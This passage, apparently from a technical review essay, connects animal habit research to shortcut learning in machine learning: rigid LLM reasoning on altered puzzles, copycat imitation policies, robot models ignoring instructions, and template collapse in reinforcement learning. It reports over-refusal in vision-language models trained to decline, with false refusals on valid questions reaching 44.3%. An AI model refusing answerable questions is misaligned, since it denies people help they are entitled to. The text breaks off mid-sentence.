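Morris and Cushman noticed that this imitation works only because the task has two possible endings, money or no money. They replaced these with payoffs from −5 to 5. Treating each payoff as a separate ending would require eleven endings and forty-four probabilities. It is much easier to think of each second-stage choice as leading to its own place, whose payoff drifts over time. A sequence planner who wins after an unexpected yellow screen learns that the yellow-left place pays well. The planner should then switch to the sequence that usually leads there, while a model-free learner still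 repeats its first choice.

In two experiments with redesigned tasks, people repeated rewarded first choices in a way that sequences couldn't explain, and they also selected whole sequences by planning. This is good evidence that the two mechanisms coexist. Morris and Cushman leave open whether the model-free part should be called a "habit". Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues discuss a proposal by Miller and others that habits come from repetition alone and involve no stored value.

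The accounts differ in which evidence the agent disregards:

| What changes | Planning each action | Stored values | A sequence already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stimulus before the action | Responds | Responds | Not applicable |
| A new stimulus between two actions | Responds | Responds | Does not respond until the sequence ends |
| The value of the outcome | Responds at once | Responds only after experiencing the new outcome | Does not respond until the sequence ends |

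Rats can have a habit and still pay close attention to its trigger. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press a different lever for each of two stimuli. After lithium chloride made them averse to the pellets, they still chose the lever that matched the stimulus, and they pressed it about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. In the two-door room from earlier, such a rat would follow the sign perfectly to a door with poisoned food behind it, so the mutual information between sign and action would be as high as before.

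A smooth action sequence isn't necessarily a habit. Delamater's *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence* describes rats that practised a sequence for 20 or 60 days. By an overall measure, both groups' behaviour was still goal-directed after the reward lost its value.

### Practice does not reliably produce habits

Later animal experiments don't support the general rule, suggested by Adams's result, that enough practice will turn any action into a habit. In the 1980s, Colwill and Rescorla gave rats long training on several actions with different rewards, and the rats stayed sensitive to devaluation. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol after free access to it. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental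 learning* reports that rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions but responded to it after 16, which is nearly the reverse of the usual pattern.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) proposes that habit formation depends more on how predictable the reward is than on the amount of practice. In the experiments that led to this view, a tone signaled when pressing could earn rats pellets. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats were still goal-directed, although about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when rats press freely without a tone. The reason seemed to be that only half the tones had brought a pellet. When every tone brought at least one, the rats formed a habit.

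Bouton suggests that actions become habits because animals stop attending to them once the reward is fully predictable. But predictability isn't the whole explanation, because when the cue was a lever sliding into the chamber instead of a tone, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was certain.

Human experiments have been less successful still. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training. In one of them, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that no more shocks would come from that side. If the longer training had created a habit, the 99-trial group should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist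 more than the 6-trial group, but it didn't. Of the other four attempts, one used loud noise, one used a computer game, and two repeated a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and others in which three days of practice had seemed to create a habit of working for snacks.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which people practised pressing a key for three days, after which pressing it made rewards less likely. They cut back as much as people with less practice, so the test didn't show that the extra practice had formed a habit.

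One reason may be that people can override a habit if they have time. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, participants switched between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. Those with the most practice were more biased towards the familiar set when they answered within about half a second to a second. The bias largely disappeared when they answered after two and a half to three seconds. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, also put people under time pressure. Participants made errors that came from the old responses and reported that well-practised responses felt more automatic, but extra practice didn't make participants less flexible.

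A more basic problem is that the test identifies a habit by the absence of a difference between two conditions, which can have other causes. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may be confused or have forgotten what the action leads to. The experiment may also be too small to detect a difference that exists.

People may also keep working for a reward because they still value it. Pool and others ran a large repetition of the snack experiment, in which about two thirds of participants kept working for a food after eating their fill of it. They suggested that the task was effective enough to produce habits in a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food. The participants knew they wouldn't have to eat it immediately, and some may have planned to save it for later.

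To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. After one or three days of training, one of the two outcomes began to cost participants money instead of earning it. Most of the 107 participants included in the analysis stopped working for that outcome, and the amount of training made no difference. Those who didn't stop were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the change. The researchers also reanalysed data from two of the earlier snack experiments and found that people for whom the devaluation had worked less well looked more "habitual".

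This result means that an unchanged response is evidence of a habit only if the experimenter has checked that the outcome lost its value for each individual. Humans may still form habits, since the task gave people time to override any they had. The result also doesn't undermine the evidence from Adams's rats, which pressed less once pellets returned and so had clearly learned to dislike them.

### Policy compression

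An agent can also stop responding to its situation because responding takes effort. In the theory of policy compression, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping what Liu and Gershman call policy complexity, the mutual information between states and actions, under some limit. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto P(a)\,\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ across all states. The number $\beta$ depends on the limit, and a tighter limit means a smaller $\beta$. Because $P(a)$ is an average over the policy itself, the two have to be solved for together.

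The state enters the formula only through $Q(s,a)$. As $\beta$ falls to 0, the exponential approaches 1 for every state and action, which leaves $\pi(a \mid s) = P(a)$. The agent then chooses actions with the same probabilities in every state. The usual model of noisy choice leaves out $P(a)$, so a low $\beta$ makes all actions equally likely, whereas under policy compression it makes the agent favour the actions it takes most often.

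The table shows how strong this effect can be in the two-door room with the accurate sign. It gives the best policy for several values of $\beta$, first when the left door is correct 90% of the time and then when each door is correct half the time.

| $\beta$ | 90/10 room: goes right when the sign points right | 90/10 room: average reward | 50/50 room: goes right when the sign points right | 50/50 room: average reward |
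|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.90 | 88% | 0.88 |
| 2.94 | 53% | 0.95 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.99 | 99% | 0.99 |

As $\beta$ falls, the policy's dependence on the sign fades gradually in the 50/50 room. In the 90/10 room, it disappears completely once $\beta$ drops below $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. $P(\text{right})$ is then zero, and because the formula multiplies by $P(a)$, the agent never goes right, however clear the sign is. At a $\beta$ of 2, an agent follows the sign fairly well in the 50/50 room but ignores it in the 90/10 room.

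This is the best available policy for an agent whose capacity is really limited. It becomes a problem if the room changes or if the reward understates how much the rare cases matter.

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) tested the theory on 200 people online. Participants saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a point. Each task had two versions with the same average and maximum reward, so that differences in motivation wouldn't explain the results. In one task, some images appeared more often than others. In another, the versions differed in which keys were correct for each image. A third task added time pressure.

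People's choices were biased towards the keys they pressed most often overall, even for images where another key was better. The bias was stronger when several images shared a correct key. Under time pressure, the bias grew and the mutual information between images and keys fell. Standard reinforcement learning models without a penalty on complexity couldn't reproduce this pattern.

Policy compression and habit both produce repetitive behaviour, but compression reduces the policy's dependence on observations, while habit ignores the value of outcomes. A strongly compressed policy would go left whatever the sign showed. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* kept choosing the correct lever for each stimulus but disregarded what the lever would bring them. The formula for a compressed policy has the same form as one that appears when language models are trained with a penalty for moving away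 from a reference model, with the reference model's probabilities in place of $P(a)$.

### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Language models can behave in a way that looks a lot like habit. In the classic river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for only one of them at a time. If the boat has room for all three, one trip is enough, but a model that has learned the original puzzle well might still go through the usual seven crossings.

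Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), call this tendency reasoning rigidity. They altered problems from two well-known mathematics tests and rewrote familiar puzzles so that the usual approach no longer worked. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering often overrode the changed condition and solved the familiar version. Jang and colleagues sorted the failures into three patterns: models kept reinterpreting the problem instead of accepting its plain meaning, decided that the condition must be a mistake such as a typo, or attended to only part of the instructions. The models tested are now well behind the best ones, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models fail like this.

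The comparison with habit fits in some ways. A familiar stimulus triggers a response that earned reward during training, and the response continues when it is no longer appropriate. The cause may also be similar to that in the two-door room when the left door was always correct. If the boat in the training texts always had room for one item, a model could get the answer right without reading that condition, so training would not have favored reading it.

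The altered puzzle, however, tests whether a model notices a difference between two similar problems, which isn't a devaluation test. Adams changed the value of the pellets and kept the lever and chamber the same, whereas the puzzle changes the stimulus and leaves the value of a correct answer unchanged. A closer equivalent could keep the original puzzle and tell the model that the user is a teacher who wants a hint for a student and has no use for the solution. A model that still gave the full solution would be acting more like the rats.

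The models' written reasoning also complicates the comparison with habit. A model that mentions the changed condition and decides it must be a typo has responded to the condition and then rejected it. That might be a reasonable guess if most near-copies of famous puzzles it encounters contain typos. This case resembles the participants who kept working for snacks because they wanted them later, and it needs a similar check. An experimenter could state that the change is deliberate and see whether the error persists. The timing of the errors is also evidence against habit. In people, the effects of practice showed up in quick answers and mostly vanished with more time, whereas these models made their errors after reasoning at length.

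Calling reasoning rigidity a habit in the psychologists' sense would also require evidence that practice causes it. An experimenter could train copies of the same model on the original puzzle different numbers of times, then test them all on the altered one. Given the animal results, the experimenter could also vary how predictable the training is by changing the size of the boat in some examples while keeping the total number of examples the same.

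## Shortcuts that make an input unnecessary

A model can ignore the boat's size in a river-crossing puzzle without acting out of habit, if the rest of the puzzle predicted the answer throughout its training. Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it predicts well in training by using an input other than the one the task is about.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on new examples from the same source as the training data, but not on examples that differ from them systematically. In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or, because the moons were smaller, by the number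 of white pixels. This network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

Testing on new pictures is the usual way to catch a network that has only memorized its training examples, but it doesn't catch a shortcut if the new pictures follow the same pattern as the training examples. Likewise, in the two-door room, nobody could tell whether a policy relied on the sign or the guard until the two disagreed.

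Collecting more data often doesn't help either. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can learn to recognize grass instead of cows, and a million more photographs will mostly show grass too. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and could guess fairly well from how common pneumonia was there. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

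The network's design also matters. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, so it could not have used location to separate the stars from the moons.

### Copying the last action

Imitation learning produced some of the clearest early examples. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person. The camera's view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from this light without detecting pedestrians. It fails on the road because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. The same network drives well if the dashboard is hidden during training.

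To test this idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the extra information made the network better at predicting held-out demonstrations but worse at playing. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and others, in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one that wasn't. But in simulation it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other policy, although the number varied a lot between drives.

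Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the most common form of this failure the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes for many steps, then accelerates for many steps once the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is right at every step except the one where the light changes. When the policy drives by itself, the previous action is its own, so it never stops braking. The policy can infer the previous action from two consecutive camera frames, so it doesn't need that action as a separate input.

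To look for copycats, Wen and colleagues trained imitators on six simulated robot tasks and measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. The imitators were more predictable than the experts in all six. For the humanoid, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for its imitator. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the lower its reward tended to be. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

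The previous action often helps to predict the next one, so removing all trace of it would discard useful information. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to guess the previous action from the correct next action and the policy's internal summary of its observations. The policy learned to make these guesses fail. It could do so by discarding information about the previous action that had no bearing on the next one, and the training did not push it to discard the rest.

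Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that attributes them to compounding errors instead. The paper treats all failures of this kind as an unsolved problem in imitation learning, because nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

Guo and colleagues also prove that one version of this shortcut doesn't go away with more data. Suppose a large robot model is frozen and a small add-on learns to correct it, using data from moments when a person takes over. The add-on's target is the person's action minus the large model's action. If the add-on receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly and learn the person's whole action from scratch, so the large model contributes nothing. They show that this is the same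 learning problem as imitating the person directly. To prevent this, they withhold the large model's action from the add-on.

### What a model loses by ignoring the image

How much worse does a model do in training if it ignores one of its inputs? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give an exact answer for models that answer questions about images. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the correct answer. The usual training loss is the model's average surprise at the correct answer, $-\log_2 p(A \mid Q, V)$. (The logarithm to base 2 gives the result in bits.)

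Suppose that in some context the correct answers follow a distribution $p$ and the model predicts a distribution $r$. Its average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{A \sim p}\left[-\log_2 r(A)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when $r = p$. The best a model can do is therefore to predict the true distribution, and its remaining loss is the entropy of the answer. The rest takes three steps:

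1. For a model that uses the image, the context is the question and the image together. Its lowest possible loss is $H(A \mid Q, V)$.
2. For a model that ignores the image, the context is the question alone. Its lowest possible loss is $H(A \mid Q)$.
3. The difference is what the second model loses by ignoring the image:

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

This is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the image, given the question. If we treat the sign in the two-door room as the image, ignoring it loses 0.469 bits when the left door is correct 90% of the time, and nothing when the left door is always correct.

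The same formula explains why policies so easily learn to copy their previous action. Suppose a traffic light is red half the time and has a 1% chance of changing at each step, and the driver always obeys it. The camera alone provides 1 bit of information about the driver's action, but it adds only 0.081 bits per step for a policy that already knows the previous action. A policy that ignores the camera and assigns 99% probability to repeating the last action therefore comes within 0.081 bits per step of a perfect score.

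More data of the same kind doesn't widen this gap, because the gap depends on the distribution. Ten times as many recordings contain ten times as many moments when the light changes, but those moments remain about the same fraction of the data. If the conditional mutual information is exactly zero, the best model that ignores the image has the same expected loss as the best model overall. If it is slightly above zero, the best model uses the image, and a perfect optimizer would find that model, but its average advantage per example stays just as small as data is added.

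Ahmed and colleagues point out that the result concerns which models score well and doesn't predict which one training will produce. Real questions also vary in how much the image helps. Across the ten fields in their benchmark, having the image raised the accuracy of commercial models by 1 to 77 percentage points.

### How training tips the balance

When two solutions score almost equally well, the learning process can favour one of them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for one way this happens. A network learns by adjusting its weights along a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. With the loss above, an example pushes up the network's score for the correct answer in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that answer.

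Suppose a network is undecided between two answers, so it gives the correct one a probability of $p = 0.5$. It then learns to answer from the question alone, and $p$ rises to 0.99. The size of the example's gradient at the logits falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the example now teaches the network very little about using the image. Only examples where the question points to the wrong answer still produce large gradients, and these are rare when the conditional mutual information is close to zero.

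*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a network trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, it relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Training for longer, using a different architecture, and applying several standard methods for preventing overfitting didn't change this.

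Vision-language models may be especially prone to this problem. Developers usually build them from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so the part that processes the question has a head start. Ahmed and colleagues give this as a reason such models neglect images, but their experiments don't isolate it from other causes.

One experiment shows how training can reward a model for answering whether or not the image supports the question. When the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was shown a blank or unrelated image, it answered as if the image supported the question 44.7% of the time. Fine-tuning it on ordinary examples, in which every question came with the correct image, raised its accuracy on correct images from 49.0% to 56.2%, but also raised its rate of unsupported answers to 96.4%.

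Gradient starvation might contribute to this, but a simpler explanation is that the training answers were short and never commented on the image, so the model may have learned to answer briefly and leave out any objection. When the researchers only instructed the original model to answer directly, its rate of unsupported answers rose to 89.9%.

### When the scene gives away the instruction

Robots that follow typed instructions can have the same problem with language. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace it to how people collect the training data. An operator usually repeats one task many times in one setting, so a scene with a cabinet almost always comes with the instruction to open the cabinet. Write $v$ for the scene, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. Then

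$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The action can't provide more information about the instruction than is still uncertain once the scene is known. This limit is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, if ten tasks are equally likely in a scene, and zero if only one task ever occurs there.

Lian and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn to depend on the instruction in such data, which slightly overstates the result. A model could still respond to a different instruction, as with the sign that never changed in training. The bound means that responding this way can't improve the model's performance on the training data, and that testing on this data can't show whether the model fails to do so.

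To find out how much the instructions mattered, Lian and colleagues trained copies of a vision-language-action model without them and compared these copies with the ordinary model on two sets of simulated tasks, RoboCasa and LIBERO. LIBERO is the most widely used benchmark for these models and has four parts.

| Test | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
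| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In LIBERO Goal, all ten tasks start from the same arrangement of objects, so a robot can't tell from the scene whether it should, for example, put a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. A success rate of 9.8% is about what guessing among the ten tasks would give. In the other three parts of LIBERO, each scene goes with a single task, so a robot could do well without any instruction.

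These results show when a robot needs its instructions, but not always whether it uses them. The ordinary model must have used language in LIBERO Goal to reach 97.4%. The table doesn't show whether it also used language in the other parts, where the scene alone was usually enough.

The RoboCasa average also combines tasks with different results. With 50 trials per task, a difference of 3.2 points could be chance. But on the four tasks that involved moving an object from a plate, the model with instructions succeeded 58.5% of the time and the model without them 42.0%. On six tasks that involved putting something away and closing a door or drawer, the model without instructions did slightly better.

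In another experiment, Lian and colleagues trained models on two large collections of real robot recordings. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They describe these losses as comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In a simulator that looked different from the recordings, the model trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary model succeeded 55.2% of the time.

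### Reaching for an object that isn't there

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary models on instructions and scenes that didn't match their training. The standard LIBERO test reuses the training tasks with tiny changes to the starting positions, so they made larger changes. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters.

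The salad dressing task comes from LIBERO Object, where models can succeed without instructions, so one would expect these failures from a policy that uses the camera mainly to recognize a familiar scene. But they are individual demonstrations, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often they occurred. The test with random letters is also ambiguous, because a robot that has never had the option of refusing has to do something, and the usual task is a reasonable guess. Asking for a different object in the same scene would better test whether the robot uses the instruction.

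Zhou and colleagues report that two well-known robot models, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time once the object had moved by more than 0.2 simulator units. A newer model, π0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4 units. These robots responded to some aspects of the scene, but not reliably to the object's position.

The benchmark's scores for reworded instructions may be misleading. According to the title of a bug report cited in *RageVLA* (2026), the reworded instructions never reach the policy. If that's correct, a high score on this part would not show whether a robot understands paraphrases.

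Later systems do better on such tests. *APT* (2026) reports success rates of 80.1% with changed object layouts and 77.6% with changed language on LIBERO-Plus, a similar benchmark. Guo and colleagues got 99.6% on a selection of LIBERO-Plus tasks with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, using only suitable prompts. However, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the opposite shortcut in robot models, in which the instruction overrides what the robot sees.

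### Rewarding actions that reflect the instruction

There are two broad ways to make an ignored input matter. One is to change what training rewards, and the other is to change the examples so that ignoring the input leads to mistakes. LangForce does the first. It adds a reward for actions that carry information about the instruction:

$$\log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)} = \log_2 \frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

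The left side compares how likely the action is with and without the instruction. The right side measures how much the action would help an onlooker guess the instruction. The two are equal by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to be asked to put a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. Moving the bowl towards the drawer raises the probability of the drawer instruction from one half to one, which scores 1 bit. Picking up the bowl fits both instructions, so it scores nothing. If the scene allows only one task, the instruction is certain from the start and no action can score anything. The formula can therefore strengthen a weak dependence on language, but it can't create one if every scene allows only one task.

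On the simulated tasks where the ordinary model succeeded 55.2% of the time, LangForce reached 66.5%. On a real robot arm sorting vegetables, it succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary model. The method also changes the network's structure and trains it to predict actions both with and without the instruction. These changes, without the reward for information, raised the simulated success rate to 61.3%.

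The term that Lian and colleagues train also differs from the formula. It predicts the instruction from a summary of the planned action, but the network computes this summary before it processes the instruction. The summary depends only on the scene, so it contains no information about the instruction that the scene lacks. The measured gains are therefore better evidence that the method works than that it works for the stated reason.

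The method's main drawback is that training takes more computation, because the network has to process each example in two ways. Lian and colleagues say that the increase is small, since both versions can share the image processing, and that the finished robot runs no slower. The reward's weight also has to be chosen carefully, as tripling it brought the success rate back down to 61.6%. Lian and colleagues regard collecting more scenes with several possible tasks as the more fundamental solution, but doing this for existing data is expensive.

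### Teaching a model to decline

TIDE, a method Ahmed and colleagues propose for vision-language models, changes the training examples to address a gap that remains even if a model uses images well. Ordinary training never includes a question with a missing or unrelated image, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model would respond to such a question. Two models can therefore behave identically on every training example and still respond differently to a blank image.

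TIDE has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that connects images to language to match each question with the correct image from a set of five. The second shows the model each question four times:

- with the correct image, where it should answer
- with a blank image, where it should say that the image is blank
- with an image from the same field, such as another chest X-ray, where it should say that the image doesn't show what the question is about
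- with an image from a different field, where it should say the same

The researchers applied both stages to ten models, some more than once, in 15 training runs. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of questions with blank or wrong images. Afterwards the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. Another model judged the answers, and comparison with human judgements suggests that it overestimated both rates.

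The trained models also refused to answer some questions that came with the correct image. In four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate of these false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. A run of InternVL3-8B reduced unsupported answers to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Leaving some examples out is the easiest way to see which ones matter. The table shows the results of Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections of examples, using only the second stage. The middle three columns give the rate of unsupported answers.

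| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, different field | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

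A model that has learned to recognize blank images still answers questions when given the wrong image. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions doesn't help much either, because it can identify those questions from the text alone. It needs examples in which the question stays the same and only the image determines whether it should answer. Wrong images from the same field remain the hardest, since the model has to detect details that distinguish, for example, one chest X-ray from another.

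Developers can adjust the balance between false refusals and unsupported answers after training. In one run, making the first word of a refusal less likely reduced false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from 6.0% to 10.3%. A separate program that checks whether the image matches the question can block unsupported answers about as well for this model. But the original model still produces the answers that get through, and it answered fewer questions correctly overall than the trained one.

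Ahmed and colleagues also prove a theorem about TIDE, but it doesn't cover the training they mainly used. The theorem concerns a loss that rewards a model for giving the correct answer a higher probability with the correct image than with other images. A model that ignores the image gives every image the same score, so it does no better than chance at identifying the correct one. When this loss is added to the usual one, such a model therefore can't be the best solution, provided the image carries any information about the answer.

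In the main experiments, the first stage compares the image with the question and never uses the answer. The theorem's loss instead compares images with one another and provides no target for a blank image, so a model can satisfy it and still answer when given one. In a preliminary study, that loss reduced unsupported answers only from 75.9% to 71.8%. Used alone, the main experiments' first stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's unsupported answers from 45.0% to 72.6%. In one comparison on the same model, the second stage alone produced 6.1% unsupported answers and 22.2% false refusals, while both stages together produced 6.0% and 29.2%.

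## How reinforcement learning can make outputs independent of the input

The models in the previous section mostly learned from examples of correct actions or answers, and they could neglect an input because something else predicted those examples almost as well. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem without being shown a correct answer, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. This can weaken the model's dependence on the problem even when no other input predicts the answer.

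In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call template collapse, in which a language model's output varies from sample to sample but hardly depends on the input. They trained small models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks that included mathematics problems, an icy maze called FrozenLake and Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The model writes out its reasoning before it moves. After template collapse, it might write, in many different wordings, that it will study the grid and plan a safe route, without ever mentioning where the boxes are.

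### Two sources of variety

Let $X$ be the prompt, meaning everything the model has received and written so far, and let $Z$ be the reasoning it writes next. Then

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

This rearranges the definition of mutual information. The total variety of the reasoning is the variety that comes from differences between prompts plus the variety that remains when the prompt stays the same.

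Suppose four prompts are equally likely. For each prompt, one model picks at random from four lines of reasoning that it uses only for that prompt. Its reasoning has an entropy of 4 bits, 2 from the prompt and 2 from the random choice. Another model picks at random from 16 stock lines of reasoning that would fit any prompt. Its reasoning also has an entropy of 4 bits, but all of it comes from the random choice.

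Developers often track $H(Z \mid X)$ during training, because a fall can mean that the model has begun to repeat itself. In the example, this number is 2 bits for the model that responds to its prompt and 4 bits for the one that doesn't, so the model with the stock lines looks healthier. Wang and colleagues use both terms to distinguish four regimes:

| | Depends on the prompt (high $I(X;Z)$) | Hardly depends on the prompt (low $I(X;Z)$) |
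|---|---|---|
| **Varies between attempts (high $H(Z \mid X)$)** | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| **Hardly varies between attempts (low $H(Z \mid X)$)** | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

An entropy monitor detects low-entropy collapse, but it also flags compressed reasoning, which may be perfectly good, and it misses template collapse. In the runs where Wang and colleagues took no countermeasures, entropy stayed high while their estimate of mutual information fell, and the success rate fell later. Checking the output's format didn't help either, since some runs had almost perfect formatting but low mutual information.

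### Matching reasoning to its prompt

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly, because there are far too many possible texts. Wang and colleagues instead test whether a piece of reasoning reveals which prompt it came from:

1. Take a batch of prompts from training, with several samples of reasoning for each.
2. For every sample, calculate how likely the model would be to write exactly that text after each prompt in the batch.
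3. Guess that the sample came from the prompt that makes it most likely.
4. Count how often the guess is right.

If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, the guesses are right only by chance, which is 1.56% of the time for a batch of 64 prompts and 12.5% for a batch of 8, the size used in most of the training runs.

For example, suppose three prompts ask a model to make 24 from 4 and 6 (A), 10 from 3 and 7 (B), and 15 from 3 and 5 (C). The table gives invented scores for two models, with one sample per prompt. Each score is the base-2 logarithm of the text's probability, so a score closer to zero means a more likely text.

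| Reasoning | Score after A | Score after B | Score after C | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, written for A | −20 | −32 | −30 | A, right |
| Specific, written for B | −31 | −18 | −29 | B, right |
| Specific, written for C | −33 | −28 | −19 | C, right |
| Template, written for A | −15.2 | −15.1 | −15.3 | B, wrong |
| Template, written for B | −14.0 | −14.1 | −14.2 | A, wrong |
| Template, written for C | −16.1 | −16.2 | −16.0 | C, right |

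The specific reasoning includes the numbers, so it is about a thousand times less likely after the wrong prompt, and all three guesses are right. The templates are about equally likely after any prompt, and one guess in three is right, as expected by chance.

Counting correct guesses throws away how clear each match was. Wang and colleagues therefore also compare a text's probability after its own prompt with its average probability over all $P$ prompts in the batch:

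$$\log_2 p(z \mid x_{\text{own}}) - \log_2\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j} p(z \mid x_j)\Big).$$

Averaged over the samples, this is about 1.58 bits for the specific reasoning, almost the maximum of $\log_2 3$, and about 0.03 bits for the templates. The version they used most also adjusts for text length and how much the scores vary.

Wang and colleagues prove that partial collapse lowers the mutual information. If a model uses a prompt-independent template a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, the mutual information falls to at most $1 - \alpha$ times its former value. A model that distinguished the three prompts perfectly and then switched to templates half the time would have at most 0.79 bits of mutual information left.

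However, a model that copied the numbers from the prompt and then continued with a template would match its prompts very well without using the numbers. The test also examines only the reasoning, not the moves that follow it.

Wang and colleagues compared their measures of mutual information with task success across runs that used different training settings. The best measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The positive sign makes mutual information a more useful indicator than entropy, but the correlation is only moderate, and many runs with high mutual information must have done worse than runs with less. Some of the settings also changed how training selected its prompts, which could have affected both mutual information and success.

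### When every attempt earns the same reward

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all of the model's attempts earn similar rewards. Training compares each attempt with the average for the same prompt. If attempt $g$ earns $R_g$ and the average is $\bar R$, its advantage is $A_g = R_g - \bar R$, and the part of the update that comes from the task is

$$g_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} A_g \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_g \mid x),$$

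where $G$ is the number of attempts, $\tau_g$ is the text of one attempt and the gradient shows how to make that text more likely. Sokoban gives 10 points for solving the puzzle and takes away 0.1 for each action. If all 16 attempts fail after ten actions without moving a box onto a target, they all earn −1. Every advantage is then zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update.

When the rewards differ only slightly, the task gradient is small. Its size obeys

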